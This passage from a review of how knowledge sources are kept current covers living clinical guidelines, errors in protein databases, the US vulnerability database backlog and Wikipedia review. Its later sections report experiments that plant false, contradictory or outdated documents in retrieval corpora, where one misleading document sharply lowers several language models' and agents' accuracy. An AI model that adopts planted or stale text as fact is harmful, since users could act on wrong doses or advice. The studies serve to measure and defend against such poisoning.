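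The Spanish figures show the same mixture. Among recommendations still valid at the start of each year, about 8.0% failed in the first year, 6.8% in the second, 5.1% in the third and 4.3% in the fourth. The rate would decline this way if recommendations in busy fields failed early and left more durable ones behind, though with only 25 failures the decline could be chance. Recommendations with the most new studies were more likely to need an update, but a recommendation's subject and strength made no clear difference. Shojania and colleagues, however, found that cardiovascular reviews went out of date at 2.7 times the rate of others.

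The largest study of individual recommendations comes from the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes guidance for the health service in England. *Lifespan of COVID‐19 living guideline recommendations* (McFarlane, Mercer and colleagues, 2024) tracked 1,182 recommendations in 26 guidelines from March 2020 to August 2022. The median lifespan was 739 days, compared with about five years for whole NICE guidelines in an earlier study. The median was 335 days for advice on drugs and 775 days for advice on other treatments, such as breathing support and rehabilitation.

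These lifespans partly reflect editorial decisions. A recommendation's lifespan ended when NICE updated or withdrew it, and many of the changes to advice on organising services were withdrawals. Recommendations based on committee consensus lasted longer than those based on quantitative evidence, at 739 days against 321. This does not show that opinion is more durable than data, because there may have been fewer studies that could overturn a consensus.

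Checking everything often would catch advice that goes out of date quickly, but most checks find nothing to change. According to *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results*, only 3% to 9% of updates to Cochrane reviews change their results and conclusions. For its guideline on the long-term effects of COVID-19, NICE assessed 11,405 studies in 2021 and 13,181 in 2022, found no urgent reason to update and eventually moved to less intensive monitoring. Searching was more productive for cancer guidelines. *Improving the use of research evidence in guideline development* describes a programme with 20 of them, in which a year of searching produced 80 pieces of new evidence, 19 of which helped to change recommendations in six guidelines.

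An old date doesn't prove that a text is wrong. Li and colleagues found that 64.3% of 8,477 Cochrane reviews had never been updated, and that the median gap between updates for the rest was 57.2 months. Some of the reviews that were never updated cover questions on which nobody has done new research. Others are out of date, and readers can't tell which are which from the date alone. A second date, showing when an editor last checked the text and left it unchanged, would make it much easier to tell them apart.

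### How a living guideline works

Editors of a living guideline search continually for new evidence and revise individual recommendations as it arrives, rather than at fixed intervals. The Stroke Foundation in Australia began working this way around 2018 with a guideline of nearly 300 recommendations on 88 topics.

The project began with monthly searches for new randomised trials and systematic reviews. Staff extract the data from relevant studies and update a summary of the evidence and considerations behind each recommendation. Three to five clinical experts review the summary with people who have had a stroke or cared for someone who has. If they think the advice should change, they draft new wording, and a steering group covering several professions decides whether to approve it. The foundation then publishes the revised recommendation on MAGICapp, an online platform, and emails registered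 users.

A new study triggers a review of the advice but seldom changes it. Turner, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *How frequently should "living" guidelines be updated?*, looked at 44 of the topics. Since 2017 the editors had added studies to the evidence summaries for 40 of them. They had changed the recommendations for eight topics and were revising them for another six. Turner and colleagues also asked the experts how often to search for new studies. The experts supported continual updating in nearly all of their 57 assessments of individual topics, but favoured monthly searches in only three. Their most common answer was once a year. One expert complained of "lots of work for little relative change", and the record roughly supports this.

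Turner and colleagues describe the goal as revising advice within months of new evidence. NICE was faster with COVID-19. It searched every week, checked important ongoing trials every month and took 29 days on average from the first trigger to the published change. A study that appeared just after one search could therefore have changed the advice about five weeks later. McFarlane and colleagues attribute this speed to a standing panel that NICE could convene when needed and to the reuse of data from other organisations. The emergency probably helped too, so the same staff might not update a guideline on back pain as quickly.

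The stroke guideline's development group had 102 clinical experts for nearly 300 recommendations, about one expert for every three, whereas seven attorneys maintain the whole United States Code. Stroke specialists must judge whether a new trial is sound and whether it should change treatment, while the attorneys don't have to ask whether a law is a good one. *Is it possible to make ‘living’ guidelines?* (Wiles, Hibbert and colleagues, 2024) reports what the guideline's developers said when asked about this burden. Of the 41 who answered, 23 said the living process had increased their workload, and several wanted it to be more predictable. Four said their workload had fallen because each update was smaller.

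In the same evaluation, 69% of the users who responded said they trusted the living version more than the old one. Only about 1% of the foundation's mailing list responded, and they were probably its keenest readers. The number of people using the guideline's website rose from 16,517 in 2016 to 53,154 in 2020, but page views had already quadrupled when the foundation published a new edition in September 2017, before the living pilot began. The evidence that continual updating attracts readers is therefore weak, and neither the responses nor the website figures measure whether patients received better treatment.

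### What happened when funding ended

Australia's living guideline for COVID-19 was more intensive. Its editors launched it in April 2020, and *Designing, refining and reflecting on 3 years of daily evidence surveillance* describes how its surveillance team looked for new evidence every day. About 200 clinicians from an alliance of 35 organisations developed more than 200 recommendations. In December 2022 the alliance announced that the federal government had cut its funding, with two weeks left on the contract, according to The Medical Republic's *Covid evidence taskforce funding pulled*.

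Supporters argued that the guideline was worth its cost. One told newsGP, an Australian news site for family doctors, that the guideline's advice had led to growing use of the antiviral drug Paxlovid, which was saving lives. That may be right, but the pandemic was changing in so many ways at once that a rise in prescriptions isn't enough to prove it.

The alliance looked for other money, but according to ALEC's *What we do*, its funding ended in July 2023. The editors retired the guideline the following month. Retiring it was responsible, because a page described as continually updated becomes misleading soon after the updates end. But any hospital that had copied the recommendations into its own document store still had to remove them itself.

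The stroke guideline continued after its pilot ended, but its editors have the same worry. In the Medical Journal of Australia's *Stroke guidelines get an update*, they describe continual updating as feasible but challenging to sustain. They add that users will no longer accept a return to occasional editions, so a funder who pays for the first two years of a living guideline creates an expectation that someone else may have to meet.

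### Reference works and NICE's priorities

Many clinicians consult commercial point-of-care reference works, which summarise the evidence for use during a consultation. Their publishers tend to check for new evidence more often than guideline bodies do. Bergamaschi and colleagues counted the substantive revisions in BMJ Best Practice, which came to about 15 topics a month. The count doesn't measure how long each revision took to publish or how many necessary revisions the editors missed.

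NICE can't maintain everything at that pace and no longer tries to treat all its guidance alike. Under the rules that NICE (2025) published in October, staff monitor every piece of guidance at least by assessing information that people send in and following safety notices from the medicines regulator. When guidance comes out, NICE also decides whether to track particular events, such as the end of a trial or the arrival of a cheaper generic drug, and whether to plan a full review for when the new information should be available. A review can end in an update, a merger with other guidance, retirement or no action.

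This is a sensible answer to the problem with fixed dates, but guidance on the minimum level depends on somebody noticing that it is wrong and telling NICE. Even then, NICE reviews it only if it has the capacity. An unchanged page may mean that an expert recently found it sound or that nobody has looked, and a corpus editor should distinguish these cases.

Since May 2024 a prioritisation board has chosen most of the larger updates. By March 2026 it had made 236 decisions, including some on new topics and medical technology, according to NICE (2026). Cancer, cardiometabolic disease, mental health, and women's and reproductive health have priority for upkeep in 2026–27, and small and medium updates in these areas bypass the board. NICE's *Prioritisation board decisions 2026* gives reasons for each choice. In April the board chose to update the guideline on Barrett's oesophagus, a condition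 of the gullet, in response to newly published evidence. It declined to take on the topic of removing mistaken penicillin allergy labels from patients' records, because a specialist society already had guidance and a relevant trial was due to finish at the end of the year.

Outsiders can challenge these decisions, and occasionally they expose an inconsistency. The board had chosen tirzepatide, but not semaglutide, for a full appraisal as a treatment for type 2 diabetes in children and young people. After a query, it agreed that its reasons for leaving out semaglutide applied to both drugs and moved tirzepatide to the guidelines programme (NICE, *Report on prioritisation activity*, 2026).

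NICE also marks guidance that it has replaced or withdrawn, often with a date and a reason. For instance, a notice records that NICE withdrew its briefing on Absorb, a dissolving heart stent, in November 2017 after the manufacturer stopped making the device. But the trade magazine HSJ reported that NICE left its approval of a treatment in place even when its guidelines no longer recommended the treatment, and that it planned to start withdrawing such approvals. Until it does, a search of NICE's publications can return an approval and a guideline that contradict each other, with nothing on the approval to show that the advice has changed.

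## The record of governed databases and knowledge bases

Guideline bodies can turn down a topic when they lack the staff for it, but many public databases accept every entry, and their editors can only choose which ones to review. In biology, databases hold both reviewed and unreviewed entries, so researchers can compare their error rates. In computer security, new entries have arrived much faster than experts can review them.

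### Reviewed and unreviewed proteins

Laboratories can work out a protein's sequence, the chain of amino acids it consists of, much faster than they can find out what the protein does. UniProtKB, a public catalogue of proteins, therefore has two parts. For Swiss-Prot, curators read research papers and record what they report about a protein in a structured form. For TrEMBL, software supplies the labels. In 2015 the catalogue had over 90 million entries, according to *Shared resources, shared costs*, and most of those proteins had only been predicted from DNA.

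Labelling software typically looks for a known protein with a similar sequence and copies its label. This often produces wrong labels for enzymes (proteins that speed up chemical reactions), because closely related enzymes can carry out different reactions. In *Annotation Error in Public Databases* (2009), Schnoes, Brown and colleagues checked 7,255 entries labelled with one of 37 enzyme functions. The entries came from Swiss-Prot, TrEMBL, GenBank NR (an archive that keeps labels as scientists submitted them) and KEGG (a database of metabolic pathways). A label passed if the sequence matched the known patterns for its broad group and its specific function, contained the amino acids needed for the reaction, and scored above a cutoff for that function.

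In Swiss-Prot, the average error rate was at or very near 0% for four of the six groups into which the 37 functions fall. In the other three databases, the group averages ranged from a few percent to 63%, and for 10 of the 37 functions, more than 80% of the labels in at least one database were wrong. The test seems reliable. Published experiments contradicted it for only six of the 1,155 entries it had marked as mislabelled, and it was right about 26 of 27 proteins that laboratories studied later. However, these enzymes are harder to label than most proteins. Swiss-Prot also concentrates on well-studied proteins, so some of its advantage comes from easier material.

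Comparing the same proteins before and after review avoids the second problem. Caspi, Wilson-Mortier and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of the impact of manual curation in BioCyc*, did this for ten bacterial genomes in BioCyc, a collection of databases about organisms' genes and metabolism. Curators had changed the names of 6,753 of 26,126 proteins. Many changes only made a name follow a convention, but the team estimated from samples that about 13% of the proteins in an average genome got a name with a different functional meaning. The lowest rate, 5.3%, was in a genome that another laboratory had already curated, as one would expect if review removes errors.

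Caspi and colleagues, who work on BioCyc, counted changes, not errors. When a curator replaces "MFS transporter", the name of a broad family, with "nicotinamide transporter", the label becomes more useful, but the old one was not wrong. They nevertheless treat their rate as a minimum for mislabelling, and calculate that a researcher who looks at ten genes has a $1 - (1 - 0.135)^{10} \approx 77\%$ chance of coming across at least one mislabelled gene. It would be safer to call this the chance that an expert could improve at least one of the ten labels. Curators also make mistakes, at a rate of about 1.5% in an earlier study that the team cites.

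Studies of single enzyme groups have found even worse labels. *RNRdb, a curated database of the universal enzyme family ribonucleotide reductase* compared experts' labels for one family with those in GenBank and found that only 23% of the GenBank entries had the class, role and function all correct. A label could fail that test by being vague. In 2021, *Experimental and computational investigation of enzyme functional annotations uncovers misannotation* reported laboratory tests of 122 proteins from one enzyme class. Some catalysed different reactions from the one on their label. The study inferred that at least 78% of the class may be mislabelled. Researchers may choose such groups because they already suspect errors, so these figures are poor guides to the average.

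### How a wrong label spreads

Schnoes and colleagues found that about 40% of the entries scientists submitted to GenBank NR in 2005 were mislabelled, compared with almost none of those from 1993. They had expected labels to improve as methods did. One likely cause is that wrong labels are copied from one entry to another. For example, one entry is labelled "mandelate racemase", although its sequence fits a different enzyme, fuconate dehydratase, and eleven other entries with very similar sequences have the same wrong label.

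Suppose every time software copies a label to a new protein, there is a 5% chance that the protein does something else. If the software always copies from the most recent entry, only $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of labels are still right after ten rounds. If it always copies from a protein that somebody has tested, the error rate stays at 5%. That requires a record of which labels rest on experiments, which GenBank NR didn't keep, so Schnoes and colleagues could only infer the copying from clusters of similar proteins with the same mistake.

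Missing sources also make errors hard to correct. The team later rechecked 111 of the mislabelled entries and found that the database had corrected three. GenBank NR is an archive, and its labels belong to the scientists who submitted them. Even if they correct an entry, nobody has a list of the copies. Almost every database listed one enzyme that releases urea as one that releases ammonia, and according to Caspi and colleagues the mistake spread to numerous research projects. Swiss-Prot contains errors too. It labelled a soybean protein as one enzyme although a published experiment had shown that it was another.

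About 85% of the errors in GenBank NR were labels more specific than the evidence allowed. Schnoes and colleagues recommend naming only the broad group when that is all the evidence supports, and adding a code for the kind of evidence. Both ideas would work for other texts. If researchers have tested veldoran only in adults, the page should give a "maximum dose for adults" rather than just a "maximum dose". If a company's AI agents write summaries back into its document store, each summary needs a link to its source page, or it will not be updated when that page is corrected.

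### Could the curators keep up?

Baumgartner and colleagues argued in *Manual Curation Is Not Sufficient for Annotation of Genomic Databases* (2007) that human curators could not keep up with the databases. They borrowed a graph that software engineers use to compare the number of bugs found with the number fixed. If the gap keeps widening, the project will never finish. They treated missing annotations as the bugs and concluded that, at the current rate, manual curation would never cover all the proteins then in the databases. BioCyc's figures suggest the same. A curator needs between two weeks and three months for a single bacterial genome, and scientists have sequenced more than 100,000 of them. Even at two weeks each, one person would need about 4,000 years.

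UniProt responded by getting more use out of each reviewed entry. Its software groups closely related proteins in Swiss-Prot, finds the annotation they have in common and transfers only that to unreviewed relatives in TrEMBL. This is safer than copying from the closest match, because an error in one protein's label isn't transferred unless the rest of the group shares it.

UniProt's staff also disputed the size of the task. In *On Expert Curation and Scalability* (2017), Poux and colleagues reported that curators evaluated 50,000 to 70,000 papers a year and used 8,000 to 10,000 of them. At most 2–3% of the papers that the medical index PubMed adds each year were relevant, so they considered expert curation scalable. Poux's and Baumgartner's teams were counting different things. Sequences arrive far too quickly for anyone to review, but most of them come with no experiment for a curator to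 read. A curator's workload depends on how much new evidence needs judgment, and an organisation planning to curate a corpus should estimate this before it counts pages.

### The vulnerability database that fell behind

When someone discovers a security flaw in software, an international scheme called CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) gives it a number and publishes a short record. The US National Vulnerability Database, run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), copies the record within about an hour. Its analysts, who are contractors, "enrich" it with a severity score, a category for the cause, references, and a list of affected products and versions in a standard format. Security software uses the list to find computers that have the flaw. Assigning the scores and listing the affected products take up about 80% of the analysts' time.

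Until 2024 the analysts generally kept up. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of NIST’s Management of the National Vulnerability Database* (2026) explains why they fell behind. NIST had known since July 2022 that its contractor could not take part in the renewal, because the contract was reserved for small businesses and a larger company had bought the contractor. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which had been paying about half of the database's costs, also stopped its funding. In February 2024 the contract lapsed without a replacement, and enrichment virtually stopped. NIST signed a new contract in May but didn't have a fully trained team until November.

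The backlog was about 13,000 records at the start of June 2024. NIST promised to clear it by the end of September, which required enriching about 6,200 records a month. The inspectors estimated that a fully trained team with no other duties could have enriched 5,300 a month, and NIST never exceeded 5,000. By the end of 2025 the backlog had passed 27,000.

The inspectors also measured the kind of failure rate that an editorial safety function would need. CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are already using, and federal agencies have two weeks to fix each one. The inspectors set a benchmark of one weekday for analysts to enrich a flaw after it entered the catalogue. The analysts missed it for 34% of 226 such flaws. NIST had not set its analysts a deadline for these flaws, but the figure shows how slow an expert team can be even with its most urgent entries.

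Poor record-keeping added to the delay. In May 2024 CISA began publishing its own enrichment data, but NIST's system could not show who had supplied a given field. NIST refused to use CISA's data while it would look like the work of NIST's own analysts, and the problem lasted until March 2025. The inspectors criticised this caution, but hiding the data's origin would also have been a bad solution. A simple provenance field could have let NIST use the data and show where it came from.

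To see how consistent severity scores are, the inspectors had pairs of their own specialists rate 69 flaws. The two raters chose identical settings for only eight flaws (12%). This is a strict test because the scoring standard has eight settings per flaw, so raters who independently agreed on each setting 77% of the time would match on all eight only $0.77^8 \approx 12\%$ of the time. NIST's analysts also get several months of training and double-check every score. Using a model instead wouldn't obviously help, since the inspectors found a similar level of inconsistency when they tried one.

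In April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every record. Harold Booth, a computer scientist there, told a conference that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). The analysts had enriched nearly 42,000 records in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but submissions had grown by 263% since 2020. ITPro reports that they now give priority to flaws in CISA's catalogue, which they aim to enrich within one business day, and to flaws in software that the federal government uses or classes as critical. NIST (2026) labels the rest "Lowest Priority" and enriches them only if someone asks and staff have time. It moved the backlog from before March 2026 to "Not Scheduled". It also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitting organisation has already provided one.

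The new labels show users which records nobody has analysed, much as legislation.gov.uk lists amendments that its editors have yet to apply. But an AI system could easily misread "Lowest Priority" as a rating of how dangerous a flaw is. The label refers to the record's place in NIST's queue, and NIST warns that such flaws may seriously affect the systems that have them. A label like "Not yet analysed" would be harder to misunderstand.

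The inspectors had projected that the number of new flaws would pass 60,000 in 2026. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that it had passed 100,000 by 18 November. At the previous year's pace, NIST's analysts would enrich fewer than 42% of these flaws. AI adds to the analysts' work by helping people find flaws, but NIST hopes it will also help with the editing. In August, NIST published 30 questions about modernising the database, including how to use AI and automation (Poireault, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*). NIST's *ITL AI Webinar* (2026) says that work has begun on an AI agent to help enrich records.

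### Holding Wikipedia edits for review

NIST publishes first and adds the expert analysis later, while some editions of Wikipedia review edits they consider risky before publishing them. The German edition, which introduced the system in 2008, hides changes by newcomers and people without accounts from ordinary readers until an experienced editor approves them. The English edition uses a similar system on a small share of its pages.

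Critics objected to the delay, which according to news reports in early 2009 could reach three weeks on the German edition. They also feared that newcomers would give up if their edits did not appear. In *The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation*, Tran, Champion and colleagues (2022) studied data from 17 language editions and found that the system was very effective at keeping poor edits from readers. They found some evidence that people without accounts contributed less, but the effects on the amount and quality of editing were moderate at most.

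Approval on the German edition means mainly that an edit contains no obvious vandalism, which is a much weaker guarantee than review by a Swiss-Prot curator. A page marked "reviewed" should therefore also list what the reviewer checked. Holding edits for approval also doesn't reveal contradictions between articles, which researchers now use AI to look for. An organisation might still want the system for a manual that many employees can edit, especially since a few corrupted passages can change a model's answers. But the system doesn't help with pages that go out of date because nobody edits them.

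### Version control and audit trails for RAG

Developers have begun to build similar controls into the document stores behind AI systems. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. The assistant would help operators diagnose faults in the Fast Interaction Trigger, a detector that the ALICE experiment needs in order to record physics data.

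Only official sources, such as approved procedures and selected log entries, may enter the corpus. Experts give each new document a type, tags for the equipment it covers and the period for which it applies. When a new procedure replaces an old one, the old one leaves the corpus or is marked obsolete. Software builds the search index from a numbered snapshot of the corpus. Every chunk keeps its document's identifier, version and timestamp, which the operator sees next to the answer. These details would help with the veldoran page whose warning ended up in a different chunk from the dose. An audit trail records all changes to the corpus, so that after a bad recommendation investigators can find out what the assistant had available.

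The design is a sensible proposal, but it has no results yet. A validity interval works if experts know when a procedure will lapse, for instance at the end of a period of data-taking, but nobody can enter an end date for a dose limit that a committee has not yet reconsidered. The index is also rebuilt only periodically, so a retired procedure could stay searchable until the next rebuild. In the planned evaluation, operators mark each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect. They may not recognise an outdated procedure, so it would be worth planting a few to see whether the assistant repeats them.

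ContextNest, the scheme that lets only published documents reach a model, keeps a version history that reveals tampering. For each version, software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the text, author, time and version number, and links it to the previous version's hash. The hashes can't prevent tampering, but if someone secretly alters an old version, they no longer match. Checkpoints record the state of the whole collection, and an audit trace records which version an agent read and which checkpoint was current. An investigator could therefore establish in December whether the hospital's assistant had read the 40 mg page in October, and who had approved it.

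Sulpovar and colleagues tested parts of this scheme. In one experiment they put 30 questions to a collection seeded with outdated versions. With ContextNest's selection, 29 answers (97%) were good enough, compared with 27 or 28 (90–93%) for a standard keyword search, a difference that could easily be chance. ContextNest also needed only about a third as much input text, which is a more convincing advantage, but the team had designed the test to isolate the problem its scheme addresses.

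The other experiment repeated 50 queries on 1,060 documents to see whether the same documents came back each time. They always did with ContextNest and with keyword search, but a search based on embeddings gave varying results for 80% of the queries. That complicates an audit, because an investigator who repeats the nurse's question may not get the same passages she did. Recording what the model read solves this with any search method. A system that returned the 40 mg page every time would get a perfect score for stability, so the score is weak evidence of safety.

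Pan and Yu (2026), in *Training a Knowledge Base*, measured a different kind of upkeep, in which an AI agent reorganises the store. The agent answers a practice question, sees the correct answer, and then adds links and index pages that should make similar questions easier. The main test used 5,864 sentences about 500 fictional people. When a separate model answered the practice questions from the reorganised store, its F1 score (overlap with the correct answer, from 0 to 1) rose by 0.294, and it needed 25% fewer steps. On new questions, the F1 gain was 0.176 if the practice questions had covered both topics, and close to zero if they had covered neither.

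All the original sentences were true in the fictional world, and the agent received the correct answers, so the experiment supports letting models do the filing but did not test whether they can judge if a text is right or current. Even the filing went wrong in an early trial without instructions to keep the store lean, when an agent made a well-organised store five times larger and lowered the reader's score by 17 points "while every individual edit looked constructive". An editor approving those edits one at a time would probably have accepted most of them, so someone also has to test the store as a whole.

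## Experiments that change the source texts

To measure how much the state of a corpus matters, researchers can change the texts, keep the model the same and compare the answers. Some add errors or outdated advice to the texts. Others leave the wording alone and change which texts the system may search.

### Planting errors in a corpus

Yang, Ma and Du (2026), in *RAGSTRESS*, planted errors on a large scale. They started from MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. For each of 14,042 questions they generated a short reference article that names the correct option. An older language model, Claude 3 Haiku, then produced twelve faulty versions of every article, with four kinds of fault at three levels of severity:

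- Factual corruption: the article names a wrong option as the correct one and is otherwise unchanged.
- Contradiction: the right answer stays, but an added statement claims that a different option is correct.
- Numeric typo: a number in the right answer gains, loses or swaps digits, while the letter of the right option stays.
- Off-topic text, which the paper calls relevance poisoning: two or three irrelevant sentences follow the right answer.

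All 182,546 articles went into one index, and a filter controlled which of them a search could return. Each search returned the five closest matches. Five models answered the same 700 questions under 15 conditions, giving 52,500 answers. In one condition the models had no articles, in another they had clean articles, in twelve they had articles with one kind of fault at one severity, and in the last they had everything mixed together. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three severities.

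| Articles available | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.6 | 86.7 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Clean | 99.7 | 99.4 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Factual corruption | 74.7 | 52.2 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Contradiction | 89.2 | 51.0 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
| Numeric typo | 96.2 | 92.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Off-topic text | 99.3 | 98.2 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
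| Clean and faulty mixed | 95.0 | 82.4 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

Llama, a small model that answered fewer than half of the questions without articles, scored within two points of the other models when given clean articles. All five models did worse with factually corrupted articles than with none, although the difference was small for Opus 4.6.

Off-topic text did little harm because the right answer was still in the article and the model only had to skip a few sentences. Clutter in a real document store can do more damage, for instance by pushing the right page out of the search results. The figures for numeric typos are even easier to misread, because a model could ignore the garbled number and copy the letter next to it. No such letter would help the nurse if the veldoran page listed 200 mg instead of 20 mg, so the row for factual corruption is a better guide to the effect of a wrong dose.

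For factual corruption, severity made surprisingly little difference. Accuracy differed by no more than about three points between articles that named the most plausible wrong option and articles that named a clearly inferior one. Editors therefore can't count on models to reject the obvious mistakes and look only for the subtle ones themselves. For contradictions, four of the five models did worst at the middle severity level. Sonnet 4 scored 41% there and about 56% at the other two levels. This pattern may come from the way Haiku writes, since nobody checked its severity levels against human judgment.

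### Why knowledge did not protect the models

Qwen3-32B could answer more of the questions unaided than Opus 4.6 could, but with factually corrupted articles it scored 30% and Opus scored 75%. The difference lies in how each model handles conflicts between an article and its training. A model that always copied the article would score close to zero when the article was wrong, but one that ignored articles would gain nothing from good ones. Opus seems to have accepted the articles mostly on questions it couldn't answer unaided. This is close to the best a model can do without another source, because a wrong article can't supply the answers it lacks.

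Some of the gap may have other causes. The two Claude models searched and answered through a single interface, while Qwen received its articles from a separate search. The program that wrote the faults is also a Claude model. But Sonnet 4 shares both features and still lost 47 points, so they can't explain the whole gap.

How much models rely on memory rather than the text has also shifted over the years, so results from one generation of models are a poor guide to the next. Yang and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which models relied too heavily on memory when researchers swapped names in the text. *ClashEval* (2024), by Kevin Wu, Eric Wu and James Zou, then graded the conflicts by severity, much as the new benchmark grades its faults.

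The figures in the table can be used to estimate how many errors a corpus can contain before it does more harm than good. Suppose there is one article for each question and a share $f$ of the articles is factually wrong. Accuracy is then

$$A(f) = (1-f)\,A_{clean} + f\,A_{wrong}$$

and it falls to the level without any articles when

$$f^* = \frac{A_{clean} - A_{none}}{A_{clean} - A_{wrong}}$$

This is $12.7/47.2 \approx 27\%$ for Sonnet 4, and about 24% for Qwen3-32B, 46% for DeepSeek R1, 79% for Llama and 84% for Opus 4.6. Llama can tolerate many errors only because it answers so few questions correctly without the texts. Any model asked about a hospital's internal procedures would be in the same position, so even a poor corpus could raise its accuracy. But accuracy is a bad measure of safety there, because a model without a text may say that it doesn't know, while a model with a wrong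 text gives a wrong dose and cites a source for it.

The formula also implies that correcting one article in every hundred raises accuracy by about 0.7 points for Qwen and 0.25 points for Opus. Editing helps less when the model is more robust, but a good part of the benefit remained even with the best model in this test.

### When right and wrong texts compete

Opus 4.6 scored 95% when clean and faulty articles were mixed, although about 79% of the articles it received were faulty. But a model could do well on this test by going with the majority, because seven of the 13 versions of each article gave only the right option, three gave both a right and a wrong one, and three gave only a wrong one. In a neglected document store the majority may be wrong, since people have had years to copy the 40 mg page into training slides and ward handbooks. Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with the mixture than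 with no articles, even though the majority was right.

*DRNOISE* (2026) tested newer models and found a much worse result. It used research agents, which search repeatedly before they answer, and added a single misleading document to what they could find. GPT-5.4 fell from 81.7% correct to 15.7%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most resistant of the models that did well without the document, kept only 26.0%. Depending on the model, these agents switched to the planted value in 73% to 98% of the tasks they had solved before. A different agent design, MiroFlow, reduced the damage, but its accuracy still fell from 70% to 22%.

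The results may differ because these tasks took GPT-5.4 about seven searches each, which could have made a document with a ready-made answer look like a shortcut. The 95% for Opus should not reassure anyone who runs a mixed corpus, because a good page somewhere in the store doesn't offset the effect of a bad one.

The percentages in Yang and colleagues' test do not predict how often real systems will err or succeed. The articles name the correct option in the text and mark it with an asterisk in the list, which makes them almost answer keys. A model wrote all the faults, and the prompt neither warned the tested models about errors nor told them to trust the articles. Newer models have since replaced all five that were tested. The ranking of the faults is more likely than the scores to hold for real systems, and it suggests that an editor with limited time should look for false statements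 and contradictions before tidying up irrelevant material.

### Real advice that has gone out of date

Most outdated texts were once correct, and many people repeated them. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested models on 317 real reversals: 87 in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platform policies. For example, doctors used to prescribe beta-blockers routinely after a heart attack, even to patients whose hearts still pumped well. In 2024 the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a case that had made courts defer to federal agencies for four decades. For each reversal, the team prepared a one-line statement of the old position and one of the new, both from dated official sources.

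The team first asked each model the questions without any document. They kept the questions the model answered correctly, added the old statement and counted how many answers were no longer correct. Llama 3.1 70B, for instance, answered 64 medical questions correctly at first, but 58 of those answers (91%) were no longer correct after the old statement was added. Across four open models, the share of correct answers lost was 66% to 91% in medicine, 20% to 62% in law, 41% to 54% in platform policy and 17% to 35% in software. Larger models did not consistently lose a smaller share.

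These rates depend heavily on the prompt, which included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the models' own knowledge. When the prompt gave only the statement and its year, a small Qwen model still lost 37% of its correct medical answers, down from 75%, and a small Llama model lost 30%, down from 66%. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, lost 74 of 83 correct medical answers after reading one outdated statement. This result shows that a capable model can fail in this way, but because prompts matter so much, it is less useful as an estimate of how often that happens.

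The models also followed good advice. Every model that the team tested with the current statement answered at least 86 of the 87 medical questions correctly. Models' tendency to accept the text they are given makes old texts dangerous, but developers can't simply train it away, because it also makes retrieval useful.

The most useful result for editors concerns dates. The team chose 50 reversals for which official sources show when the old advice stopped applying. It gave the models the old statement with its date and varied only the date of the question, setting it first before the change and then after it. A model that handled the dates correctly would switch from the old answer to the new one.

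With dates alone, Qwen2.5 72B made a net six switches out of 50, and Llama 3.1 70B made a net seven. When the prompt also gave the date the advice stopped applying, Qwen made all 50 switches. Llama made 47 when that date was in a sentence and 50 when it was in a small table. Smaller models improved much less.

The models' failure when given only dates is partly reasonable, since old advice may still be valid. The models weren't told whether the text was still current, which somebody has to establish and record. For veldoran, "superseded in March 2026" would be far more useful than "published in 2019", provided the label stays attached to every chunk of the page. Ranking newer documents higher reduced the losses by 5 to 10 points, but incorrect dates could make this method favour the old text.

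The end-date test was easy because the models chose between two answers and the end date almost gave away the right one. Its one-line statements also lacked the context of a full guideline page, but Bergamaschi and colleagues found harm with whole pages too.

### Choosing the texts for a Long COVID assistant

Editors also decide which texts belong in the corpus. DiGiacomo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Demo*, studied this choice with a system called Guide-RAG, which answers clinicians' questions about Long COVID. The condition has more than 200 reported symptoms, no standard laboratory test and few well-tested treatments, so the literature is full of small studies and competing theories. The team compared six arrangements, all with GPT-4o writing the answers:

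- no documents
- a US consensus guideline
- the guideline and three systematic reviews
- 110 of the works that the guideline cites
- PubMed, with full texts where available
- a web search limited to peer-reviewed medical publications

A physician who specialises in Long COVID wrote 20 questions. GPT-4o compared the answers in pairs and judged which was better supported by its sources, more relevant and more comprehensive. A win counted as 100, a tie as 50 and a loss as 0. Overall, answers based on the guideline with three reviews scored between 57.5% and 65% against those based on the guideline alone, the cited works and PubMed. The overall comparison left out the web search and the answers without documents, because assessing support required retrieved passages.

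With 20 questions, a score of 65% is equivalent to 13 wins. If two corpora were equally good and there were no ties, each would still have about a 13% chance of winning at least 13 times. The score of 57.5% is even weaker evidence. The small corpus came out ahead in all three comparisons, but they aren't independent confirmations because they use the same questions and the same answers from the small corpus.

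The design raises other doubts. GPT-4o judged its own writing, and no human raters checked its judgments. A Long COVID specialist guided the choice of texts, and if the same specialist wrote the questions, they may suit those texts. The search method for PubMed was also different, in that GPT-4o first wrote a search query, so PubMed may have done worse because of the search rather than its contents.

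The worked example is more informative than the scores. The question was what role disturbances of the autonomic nervous system (which controls functions such as heart rate) play in Long COVID, and how to manage them. The answer based on PubMed recommended exercise training as a promising strategy and cited a review. According to DiGiacomo and colleagues, that review had borrowed the idea from other diseases, and specialists warn against it because standard exercise programmes can make Long COVID worse. The answer from the small corpus recommended a personal programme that starts with exercises done lying down or activities such as swimming, and advised clinicians to avoid triggering a relapse after exertion.

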